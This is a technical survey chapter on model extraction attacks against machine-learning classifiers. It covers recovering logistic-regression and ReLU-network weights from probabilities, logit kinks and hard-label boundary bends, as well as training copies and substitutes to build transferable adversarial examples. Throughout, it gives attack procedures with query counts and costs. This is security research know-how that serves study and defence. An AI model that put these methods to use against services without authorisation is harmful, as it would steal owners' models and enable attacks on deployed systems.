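The simplest kind of direct recovery treats each answer as an equation. An attacker who knows that the two-input classifier is a logistic regression with the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, but doesn't know the three parameters, can turn any probability $p$ of "positive" back into a score:

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Three queries are then enough.

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Score | Equation |
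|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 + b = -2$ |

The solution is $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = -1$, which are the target model's parameters. A student trained to convergence on these three probabilities would reach the same values, but the attacker gets them by arithmetic.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places makes the copy of such a simple model only slightly less accurate. With rounded probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12, the attacker would calculate parameters of about 1.989, −0.998 and −0.995. The copy disagrees with the target model on less than 0.1% of the unit square.

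A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ parameters, so $d+1$ queries recover it. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on several datasets in 2016, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy matched its target on all the inputs they tested.

They also extracted a model they had trained on Amazon's service to recognise handwritten digits. It had 64 inputs and ten classes, with 64 weights and a bias for each class, or 650 parameters in total. The extraction used 650 queries, took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. The copy agreed with the target model on every input they tested.

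For a softmax model like this one, 65 queries should be enough in principle. The logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities is the difference between their logits, which is a linear function of the input. Each query therefore gives nine linear equations, each comparing one of the other nine classes with the tenth class.

Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for parameters that fit all the probabilities at once, by minimising a loss much like the one used to train such models. Direct recovery closely resembles distillation here. The method is reliable because the loss has a single lowest point, so every successful search ends at the same function.

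That guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because the search for parameters can settle on values that fit the answers well but not perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters. The copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125 queries, or five per parameter.

### Finding the paths through a decision tree

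A decision tree uses a series of tests instead of a formula that can be solved. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds a class and a confidence value. On BigML's service in 2016, the confidence value depended on the training examples at the leaf, so different leaves often had different values. Tramèr and colleagues used the class and confidence value together to identify which leaf an input had reached.

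A small decision tree that uses an object's size and colour illustrates the method. An input with size 50 and colour red reaches a certain leaf. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and varies the size between 0 and 100, using binary search to find where the answer changes. It changes at 40 and 60, so this leaf must require a size between those values. Next, the attacker tries other colours to see which lead to different leaves. The attacker then repeats the process from each new leaf until none remain unexplored.

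This method took 1,722 queries to extract a 26-leaf BigML tree that assessed credit risk. A faster version worked because BigML accepted incomplete inputs. If a test needed a missing feature, the tree stopped and returned the values stored at that point, so the attacker could begin with an empty input and fill in one feature at a time, mapping the tree from the top down. This version recovered the tree's paths exactly in 1,150 queries and about ten minutes.

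The method can fail when neighbouring leaves give the same answer, because the search misses the test that separates them. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of class and confidence, so the first copy was imperfect. With incomplete inputs, the attacker needed 4,013 queries and got a copy that matched the original on every input tested.

The binary search resembles boundary-learning, but it finds where inputs move from one leaf to another, and these moves don't always change the predicted class. The attacker can therefore use the confidence values to find boundaries between leaves that hard labels would hide.

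### Reading a network's weights from its kinks

Fitting all of a neural network's parameters at once is unreliable, but an attacker can recover a ReLU network's parameters one neuron at a time. The graph of a ReLU is two straight segments that meet at zero. The network's logits are sums of such pieces, so they also consist of straight segments, joined at kinks where a neuron switches on or off. The angle of a kink depends on the weights of the neuron that causes it.

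Jagielski and colleagues turned this idea into the first practical attack that needs only a network's ordinary outputs. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, and a single neuron can illustrate it. A neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 adds $3\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ to a logit.

The attacker starts by finding a kink. Along the line where $x_2 = 1$, the neuron contributes nothing until $x_1$ reaches 1, and then its contribution rises with a slope of 6. The attacker measures the output and its slope at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 2$, extends both straight segments and calculates that they cross at $x_1 = 1$. The attacker then checks the result with one more query at the crossing point. If the output there differs from the prediction, the interval contains more than one kink and the attacker has to divide it.

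At the kink $x^* = (1, 1)$, the attacker takes a small step $\varepsilon$ forwards and backwards along each input. If $e_i$ is a step of length one in input $i$, $w_i$ is the neuron's weight for that input and $a$ is its outgoing weight, then

$$\frac{f(x^* + \varepsilon e_i) + f(x^* - \varepsilon e_i) - 2f(x^*)}{\varepsilon} = a\,|w_i|,$$

where $f$ is the logit. All the other neurons cancel out, because their contributions are straight lines near this point. The results are 6 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the first weight is twice the size of the second.

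To compare the signs, the attacker steps along both inputs together. Weights with the same sign would give 9, but the result is 3, so the signs are opposite and the weights must be in the ratio 2 to −1. Their overall scale doesn't matter, since a ReLU network's function stays the same when its neurons are rescaled. The neuron's input is zero at the kink, so $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 1 + b = 0$ and the bias is $b = -1$.

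The attacker still doesn't know on which side of the kink the neuron is active, because a neuron with weights −2 and 1 and bias 1 has its kink in the same place but is active on the other side. To tell the two apart, the attacker finds inputs that change this neuron while all the others stay at zero, and checks on which side of the kink the output moves. This step works only if the network has more inputs than hidden neurons. Once the attacker knows the whole hidden layer, they can find the output layer by solving a system of linear equations.

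Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack in 2019 on networks that classified MNIST digits. Their copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters agreed with the originals on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the copies disagreed on two images in 10,000. The attack used about 12 queries per parameter, or 1.2 million for the largest network. It never used images of digits as queries, because it depends on the network's structure and not on the task.

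### Deeper networks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the attack to networks with several hidden layers. They argued that extraction is a problem of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. A network's weights resemble a secret key, which the attacker tries to find by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. Unlike ciphers, ordinary neural networks are not designed to resist this.

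Their attack works through the layers in order, starting by identifying which kinks belong to the first layer. A first-layer neuron gives the same weight ratios at every kink it causes, but a deeper neuron's ratios vary because the layers before it change how it responds to the input. The attacker measures many kinks and keeps the ratios that recur to recover the first layer. The attacker can then calculate that layer's outputs and treat the second layer as if it were the first.

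Deeper layers are harder to measure because, for any given input, about half the neurons in the previous layer are switched off, which hides the weights attached to them. The attacker has to collect several partial measurements of each neuron and merge them. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, tried replacing ordinary ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative value through. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest network, they recovered between 51 and 57 neurons with leaky ReLUs and none with ordinary ones, probably because a leaky neuron never switches off completely. Their method had privileged access to the target model's internal values, so the result is evidence about where the difficulty lies, but an outsider could not carry out the same attack.

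Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters and one hidden layer in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003 on any input. They also extracted a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, using about 370,000 queries, and the error was even smaller.

### Why the outputs need so many digits

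The 2020 attack assumes that the target model calculates and returns its outputs as 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. It needs this precision because the formula for the kink subtracts nearly equal outputs and divides the difference by a very small step, which magnifies any rounding error. A larger step would magnify the error less, but might cross another neuron's kink.

Suppose the output is about 1 and the step is 0.0001. A 64-bit number has a rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, which becomes about 10⁻¹² after dividing by the step. The resulting error is about 0.0006 with 32-bit numbers and about 5 with 16-bit numbers. The quantities measured in the example above were 6 and 3, so 16-bit rounding would make the results almost meaningless.

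The errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of one in a million in the first layer became one in 10,000 in the second, which could make the third unrecoverable. They had to add a step that refines each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of precision on small networks that recognise MNIST digits. They compared the 2020 method with their own, which combines the changes in all the network's outputs instead of using only one. The errors below are the largest in any weight or bias of a neuron, after its weights are scaled to a combined length of one.

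| Precision of the target model | Kinks clean enough to use | Error, 2020 method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.004 | 0.0008 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

At 32 bits, the new method was about five times as precise and needed about a quarter of the queries. At 16 bits, neither method recovered useful weights. Many deployed networks run at 16 bits or fewer to save computation. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that these attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks it targets, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

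Low precision inside the model is a more serious obstacle than rounding the final answer. If only the answer is rounded, the kinks stay where they were, and an attacker can partly compensate by taking larger steps. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) notes that rounding disrupts the original attack but doesn't generally prevent extraction, which researchers have since achieved even from hard labels.

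### Direct recovery in 2025 and 2026

Other restrictions have proved easier to remove. The 2020 attack needed raw logits and a network made of ordinary ReLUs. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) recovered networks that use PReLUs, which are leaky ReLUs whose slope for negative inputs is learned during training. Their attack also works when the target model returns only its few highest probabilities, because probabilities reveal the differences between logits, and these differences have the same kinks as the logits.

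Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, worked these out during the attack. The attacker guesses the width of a layer, starting from one neuron, and continues the extraction as if the guess were right. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron, so a guess of 12 for a layer of 10 produces two zeros. Shen and colleagues used this and related signals to extract complete deep networks.

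Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have more details for an attacker to discover. Each neuron in a convolutional layer looks at a small patch of the image, and all the neurons in a group share the same weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, observed that the recovered weights are zero outside the patch, so their pattern shows how large the patches are and how far apart they lie. They exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using only a few additional queries.

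These advances apply to attackers who can send any input and receive very precise answers. Commercial services are more restrictive. Liang and colleagues found that the image services they studied rejected pictures of random noise, the kind of input that a search for kinks would use.

### Training a copy on the answers

Learning-based extraction, which is output-based distillation carried out by an outsider, needs neither precise answers nor knowledge of the architecture.

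In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues targeted an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but ignored its labels and used the target model's probabilities instead, at a temperature of 1.5. The measure of success was top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct class is among a model's five most probable. The target model reached 97.2%.

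With all the photographs, the best copy reached 94.3%. The same network reached 93.7% when trained on ImageNet's own labels, so the target's billion photographs added only about half a percentage point. With a tenth of the photographs, the gain was 1.3 points, from 83.5% to 84.8%. As in the distillation experiments, a model's answers add little for someone who already has plenty of labelled data. They help an attacker who has photographs but no labels much more, because the target model supplies labels that people would otherwise have to produce.

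The researchers further improved the copy with photographs they had not sent to the target model. Alongside the main task, they trained it to tell whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This requires no labels from anyone, but it teaches a network to recognise shapes. For the copy trained with a tenth of the labels, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.2%.

*Semi-supervised learning*, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled data, helped much more on smaller images. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier that was 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared ordinary training with MixMatch, a method that also trains the copy on its own predicted labels for unlabelled images.

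| Queries | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 queries did without it. Fidelity was slightly higher than accuracy throughout, and was 88.79% for the copy made with 250 queries. However, the attacker had all 50,000 of the target model's training images and lacked only their labels, and a real attacker would rarely have so much data.

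Experiments on commercial services suggest that this matters. In 2023, Liang and colleagues copied emotion-recognition services using a public set of face photographs, and fidelity ranged from 63.53% for Amazon's service to 83.98% for Microsoft's. Amazon's figure was low partly because its service sorted faces into eight expressions, while the photographs came from a dataset with seven. Semi-supervised learning reduced the number of queries they needed, but by less than in the 2019 experiments. *Active learning*, which chooses each batch of queries based on earlier answers, brought only marginal gains and sometimes made the copy worse.

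### Queries that have nothing to do with the task

An attacker can copy an image classifier without having images like those it was trained on. Orekondy and colleagues showed this in 2019 with an attack called Knockoff Nets. The attacker sends the target model unrelated photographs, records the probabilities it returns, and trains a copy on the photographs and those probabilities.

This works because a classifier has to return probabilities even for an image that has no correct answer. If a classifier of bird species is given a photograph of a bus, its probabilities depend on the same weights that it uses for birds, so they contain information about how it treats colours, textures and shapes. The digit experiment in which a student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any is a milder case of the same effect.

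In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues list Knockoff Nets among many attacks that use data from outside the target model's subject area. Researchers have tested Knockoff Nets with both soft and hard labels. Other attacks use no real images and generate their own queries.

So few of these attacks share the same assumptions that nobody can name a best result for learning-based extraction. For instance, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber reached a fidelity of about 90% in 2025, but that figure applies to one target model under one set of assumptions.

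Researchers have also extended the method to graph models, which make predictions about items from the links between them, such as papers that cite each other. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attacker who queried such a model with three public datasets and trained a copy that performed about as well as the original, whose developers had used five large datasets. In a simpler test, where the attacker used the target model's own graph, some copies were more accurate than the original, which means that they did not reproduce all of its decisions. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise reports that copies reproduced meaningful parts of a target model's behaviour even when the attacker had poorly matched data and few queries.

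The two families of attack produce very different copies from a similar number of queries. In the 2019 experiments, direct recovery used about 150,000 queries to copy a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters almost exactly, while the other approach used about 130,000 to make a rough copy of an image classifier with 193 million. Even if direct recovery had worked on the larger model, it would have needed more than two billion queries at the same rate of 12 per parameter.

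### Classifiers that nobody can extract efficiently

Some classifiers resist every extraction method, and others resist learning-based extraction in particular. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem that, for networks with random weights, the number of examples needed to learn a faithful copy grows exponentially with the network's depth if the method learns from averages over many examples. Ordinary training is such a method, because each step uses an average over a batch of examples. The theorem doesn't apply to direct recovery, which examines individual points. Because trained networks are not random, the theorem also doesn't establish how hard they are to copy.

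Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every extraction method, even when the attacker sees exact logits. If each input feature can take $p$ different values, then for any number $k$ there are two-layer networks only $3k$ neurons wide that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract.

Such a network works like a combination lock. Three ReLU neurons can produce a spike that is positive when a pixel has one particular value and zero when it has any other. With $k$ groups of three, a network can watch $k$ pixels and give a non-zero output only when all of them have the right values. Every other query returns zero, which reveals almost nothing about the combination, so in the worst case the attacker has to try them all. Pixels usually have 256 possible values. A lock on four pixels needs only 12 of these neurons and has

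$$256^4 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

combinations, or about 4.3 billion. At $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, trying them all would cost over $2 million. Each further pixel multiplies the cost by 256.

This limits functional equivalence but hardly affects fidelity. A copy that always returned zero would disagree with the lock on only one combination in 4.3 billion. The difference would be negligible to a thief, but it could matter a great deal to someone checking a classifier for a hidden trigger, since the missing combination might be that trigger.

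Even an attacker who found the combination would have trouble proving that the copy was complete. Testing for functional equivalence is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. In the subset-sum construction, a list of 100 numbers allows about 10³⁰ selections, and the two networks might disagree on just one of them.

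## Boundary-learning: finding where the decision changes

An attacker who gets only hard labels can't solve equations for the parameters or look for kinks in the logits. Most hard labels also add nothing to what the attacker already knows. Suppose the attacker knows that the two-input classifier is linear and that it outputs "negative" at (0, 0) and "positive" at (1, 0). Its score changes at a constant rate along the line $x_2 = 0$, so the label at (2, 0) must also be "positive", and querying that point would be a waste.

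If, as far as the attacker knows, the decision is equally likely to change anywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0), the answer at (0.99, 0) has a 99% chance of being "positive" and provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. The answer at the midpoint is equally likely to be either class and provides one bit, the most a two-class label can. Hard labels are therefore most informative close to where the boundary might be.

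### Bisection

Bisection starts from two inputs with different labels and queries the midpoint between them. One of the two halves still has different labels at its ends, so it must contain a boundary point. The attacker keeps that half and repeats. Narrowing an interval of length $L$ to $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(L/\varepsilon)$ queries, rounded up.

In a search along $x_2 = 0$ for the classifier with the score $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$, the point (0.5, 0) has a score of exactly zero, which counts as "negative".

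| Query | Input | Answer | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | negative | |
| 2 | (1, 0) | positive | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | negative | 0.5 and 1 |
| 4 | (0.75, 0) | positive | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0) | positive | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| … | | | |
| 12 | (0.501, 0) | positive | 0.5 and 0.501 |

An attacker searching along a line segment can locate the boundary point (0.5, 0) to within 0.001 using 12 hard labels. The attacker would need about 2,000 labels if the inputs were chosen at random along the same segment. A search from (0, 1) to (2, 1) covers twice the distance, so locating the point (1, 1) equally precisely takes 13 queries.

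Only one straight line passes through (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), so these 25 labels fix the boundary as $x_2 = 2x_1 - 1$. They also show which side is positive. But every classifier with a score of the form

$$s = c\,(2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad c > 0,$$

has this boundary and gives the same hard labels everywhere. The attacker has recovered the decisions but not the probabilities, because no number of further labels can reveal $c$. Three exact probabilities were enough to recover all three parameters, including the scale.

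The copy's decisions are also slightly off because each search ends with an interval, not a point. If the attacker uses the midpoint of each final interval, the copy's decisions differ from the target model's on about 0.05% of the unit square. One more query in each search halves this error.

### Linear classifiers with many inputs

In 2005, Lowd and Meek used searches of this kind to extract linear classifiers while studying how spammers might evade a filter. The boundary of a linear classifier with $d$ inputs has $d$ unknown numbers, ignoring scale, so the attacker needs about $d$ searches.

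An attacker can find a single boundary point and then measure the direction of the boundary there. For example, if the point is (1, 1), the attacker steps to (1.01, 1) and bisects along the second input to find the boundary again, at (1.01, 1.02). A step of 0.01 in the first input requires a step of 0.02 in the second, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. Repeating this for each remaining input gives all the weights up to scale.

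When Tramèr and colleagues tried the Lowd–Meek attack on two-class logistic regressions, it took 2,050 queries on average, or 50 hard labels per parameter. Solving equations had needed one probability per parameter.

The attack works only on classifiers with two classes, and the attacker must be able to vary each input smoothly. If a service itself converts categories such as "red" or "blue" into numbers, the attacker can't query the values in between.

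Tramèr and colleagues therefore also trained copies on hard labels, choosing queries in three ways. They picked inputs at random, used line searches to find inputs near the target model's boundary, or used adaptive retraining. In adaptive retraining, they repeatedly trained a copy, found inputs near its boundary, where its predictions were least certain, and queried the target model on them. This avoids using many queries to find each boundary point, because the copy's boundary serves as an estimate of the target's.

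Adaptive retraining worked best on logistic regressions, and with few queries it also beat the Lowd–Meek attack. On neural networks, neither method of searching near a boundary did much better than random inputs. The table compares the best copies made from labels alone with copies made from probabilities, averaged over several datasets.

| Target model | Queries, hard labels | Fidelity | Queries, probabilities | Fidelity |
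|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 827 | over 99% | 41 | 100% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 26,000 | over 99.9% | 260 | 100% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 108,200 | 99.16% | 5,410 | over 99.9% |

The factor of 100 between the two kinds of access comes from the multiclass models. For neural networks the factor is only 20, but the label-only copies were also worse. Fidelity was higher on test inputs than on uniformly random ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary data lie far from these models' boundaries, so a copy whose boundary is slightly off still classifies most of them as the original does.

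### The link to active learning

Learning theorists studied this problem long before anyone sold predictions online. In what they call a *membership query*, a learner chooses any input and finds out only its class. Tramèr and colleagues point out that extraction from hard labels is learning with membership queries, and they based their adaptive retraining on an active-learning algorithm. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later developed the connection in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*.

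Active learning usually selects its queries from a collection of real, unlabelled examples because people have to label them. Bisection needs made-up inputs, such as an image halfway between a 3 and an 8, which a person may be unable to label consistently. A classifier labels every input, and normally gives the same input the same label each time. This consistency matters because a single wrong label sends bisection into the wrong half of the interval, and it can't correct the error later. Membership queries therefore suit model extraction better than they suit most ordinary learning problems.

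### Training a substitute on hard labels

Two points are enough for the two-input classifier because its boundary is a straight line. An image classifier's boundary can curve and fold. For 784-pixel images, a grid with ten points in each direction along the boundary would have about $10^{783}$ points. An attacker can either accept an approximate boundary or exploit some regularity in its shape.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, settled for an approximation. They wanted a substitute model for making adversarial examples, and assumed that the attacker sees only hard labels and has almost no data. Their procedure has five steps:

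1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that fits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target model for the label of each input in the set.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled inputs.
5. Make a shifted version of every input, add these to the set and return to step 3.

The shift in step 5 depends on the substitute, whose weights the attacker knows. If the target model assigns input $x$ to class $c$, and $F_c(x)$ is the substitute's probability for that class, the new input is

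$$x' = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x F_c(x)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x F_c(x)$ measures how strongly each pixel affects the probability. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the signs, so every pixel that has an effect changes by the same amount, $\lambda$. Papernot and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Boundary-learning aims to query the target model in directions where its output is likely to vary. In tests that used random noise instead, the substitute models failed to learn.

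A step with positive $\lambda$ raises the substitute's probability for the class, which moves the input away from the decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that switching between positive and negative steps every few rounds gave a better approximation. They attribute this to pixels reaching the ends of their range when the steps always have the same sign. Negative steps may also help because they move the input towards the boundary.

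The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can stop doubling after a few rounds and shift only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs each time.

The researchers tested the procedure on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits they had uploaded. They could see only the classifier's accuracy, 94.97%, and the labels it gave. After six rounds, they used each substitute to alter 10,000 test images, shifting every pixel by up to 0.3 in the direction that increased the substitute's error. People could still read the altered digits.

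| Starting images | Substitute's accuracy | Transfer to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from the MNIST test set | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 drawn on a laptop trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The transfer rate here is the share of altered images that the target model misclassified. It slightly overstates the attack's effect, since the target also got about 5% of ordinary images wrong. Even so, the target misclassified more than three-quarters of the altered images produced with a substitute that got a third of all digits wrong. The same strategy worked against classifiers hosted by Amazon (a transfer rate of 96.19%) and Google (88.94%).

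### Does a more accurate substitute transfer better?

The trackpad substitute was 14 percentage points less accurate than the other one, but its transfer rate was less than six points lower. In a test with traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, two with 71.42%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

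In their own data on nine substitute architectures, however, the more accurate ones tended to transfer better on the digit task. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and transfer from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.88. The correlation is still about 0.81 without the one substitute that had the target model's architecture.

Substitutes with similar accuracy can still differ in how well their adversarial examples transfer. When the researchers tripled $\lambda$ to 0.3, the substitute's accuracy changed by at most 3%, but transfer at a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel fell from 22.35% to 10.82%. Accuracy depends on how a substitute classifies ordinary images, whereas an adversarial example transfers only if the target model's boundary lies in a similar direction from the image as the substitute's. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target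 model's, which would explain why adversarial examples transferred even from such rough copies.

### Following the boundary near one input

An attacker who wants only one adversarial example doesn't need to copy the target model, because *decision-based attacks* use the model's hard labels to find a nearby point on its boundary.

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, starts from an input that the target model classifies differently from the original image. It then tries small random steps, keeping those that bring the input closer to the original without restoring the original class. The input gradually moves along the boundary until it looks almost the same as the original.

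HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, replaces most of this trial and error with an estimate of the boundary's direction. At a boundary point $x$, the attacker tries $B$ small random steps $\delta u_1, \dots, \delta u_B$ and computes

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the input gets the class the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. The random parts cancel out, and the average $v$ points roughly at right angles to the boundary. For the two-input classifier at (1, 1), with "positive" as the desired class, it approaches the direction (2, −1), which is the direction of the weights. The attacker moves along $v$, bisects back towards the original image and repeats.

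These attacks test every candidate on the target model itself, so they don't rely on transfer, but the attacker has to start again for each new image. A substitute takes thousands of queries to build, after which the attacker can use it on any number of images without further queries.

HopSkipJump collects boundary points and directions but uses them only to improve a single image. The same measurements, taken all over the input space, can reveal a ReLU network's weights.

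### Reading weights from bends in the boundary

A ReLU network's logits consist of flat pieces, and its boundary lies where the two highest logits are equal, so the boundary also consists of flat pieces. It can bend only where some neuron switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses these bends in place of the kinks that earlier attacks found in the logits.

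A network with two hidden neurons shows how a bend arises. It answers "positive" when the score

$$\max(0,\ x_2) - \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 1) - 1$$

is above zero. To the left of $x_1 = 1$, the neuron with weights 2 and −1 is off near the boundary, which is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1) this neuron switches on, and the boundary continues along the sloping line $x_2 = x_1$.

The attacker uses bisection to find two boundary points close together, such as (0.2, 1) and (0.4, 1). They then move along the line through these points, checking that the boundary still follows it. Just past (1, 1), the boundary leaves the line, so the attacker has found a bend.

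The bend lies on the line where the neuron switches, $2x_1 - x_2 - 1 = 0$. To determine this line, the attacker needs a second bend caused by the same neuron. If the network had a third class, for example, one of its other boundaries might bend at (2, 3). The line through (1, 1) and (2, 3) gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor, just as two boundary points did for the linear classifier.

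With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that bends along creases. Two creases from the same neuron determine the plane where that neuron switches. With more inputs, the attacker measures the boundary's direction on both sides of a bend and calculates the crease as the intersection of the two flat pieces. Creases from different neurons almost never lie in the same plane, so the attacker can test which ones do to sort them by neuron.

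The attacker still has to find out which side of its plane each neuron is active on. Carlini and colleagues measured how far the boundary runs on each side before it bends again. An active neuron passes changes on to later layers, where they can switch other neurons on or off, so the next bend usually comes sooner on the active side. This doesn't happen at every bend, so the attacker takes a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends for each neuron. The attacker recovers one layer at a time, as in the 2020 attack. The result determines the network's decisions but not its probabilities, as with the linear classifier.

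Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers. An earlier hard-label attack had tried every combination of the sides on which neurons could be active, so each extra neuron doubled the work, and its experiments went no further than four neurons.

However, the 2024 experiment used more than hard labels. The researchers calculated the boundary's directions from the target model's weights and detected switching neurons from its internal values. They also skipped sorting the bends, which they estimated would have taken weeks. The experiment supports the geometry, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have extracted this network.

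### The dispute over polynomial time

Carlini and colleagues claimed that their attack runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. With an *exponential-time* attack, each additional neuron or layer can multiply the work.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, challenged this claim's assumption that an attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. A neuron that never switches causes no bends. The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output. But if a neuron is always on, its weights affect every later layer, and the boundary has no bend from which to read them. Leaving such a neuron out introduces errors that stop the attack from continuing.

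Carlini and colleagues had noted that their attack can't find the weights of a neuron that doesn't affect the boundary, but they considered such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how common these neurons are. In accurate trained networks, Ito and colleagues found neurons that stayed on or off through a large number of queries. The number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. This is evidence that the attack doesn't run in polynomial time on deep networks in practice, though the original argument still holds for networks whose neurons all switch often enough.

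Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *cross-layer extraction*. A neuron that is always on acts as a linear function, so its weights combine with those of the next layer. The attacker can estimate the combined effect from bends that the next layer causes. The resulting copy may not have the target model's parameters, but it gives the same answers as long as those neurons stay in their usual state, so it has very high fidelity but not strict functional equivalence.

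### Advances in August and September 2026

Sorting the bends by neuron was the slowest part of the 2024 attack, because the attack compared bends in pairs and each comparison required a large matrix calculation. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (August 2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues instead compute one vector for each bend. In wide layers, this vector is almost parallel to the weights of the neuron that caused the bend, so two bends from the same neuron have nearly parallel vectors, which a simple multiplication can detect. Sorting 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

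Using only hard labels, Chen and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They recovered the weights of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third, but did not determine on which side of its bend each of these neurons is active. They also made the first hard-label attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Neurons in a convolutional layer share their weights, so the attacker can combine bends from many neurons. Chen and colleagues recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries.

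The architecture need not be known in advance either. Liu and colleagues showed that their method for finding a convolutional network's architecture also works with hard labels, because bends in the boundary lead to the same patterns of weights as kinks in the logits.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) describes a more efficient way to identify a neuron's active side. When a neuron switches on, its weights contribute to the vector at right angles to the boundary. In the network above, that vector is (0, 1) where the neuron with weights (2, −1) is off, and (−2, 2) where it is on. The absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely they align, ignoring sign. For the neuron's weights and the vector at right angles to the boundary, this value is 0.45 on the inactive side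 and 0.95 on the active side.

Individual bends can be misleading, so the attacker combines the results from about 50 of them, with corrections for deeper layers. The attacker has already measured these directions to find the weights, so this step needs no new queries. In a test with exact measurements on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method identified the active side of 506 out of 510 neurons. The 2024 method got 337 right from the same bends, and guessing would have got about 255.

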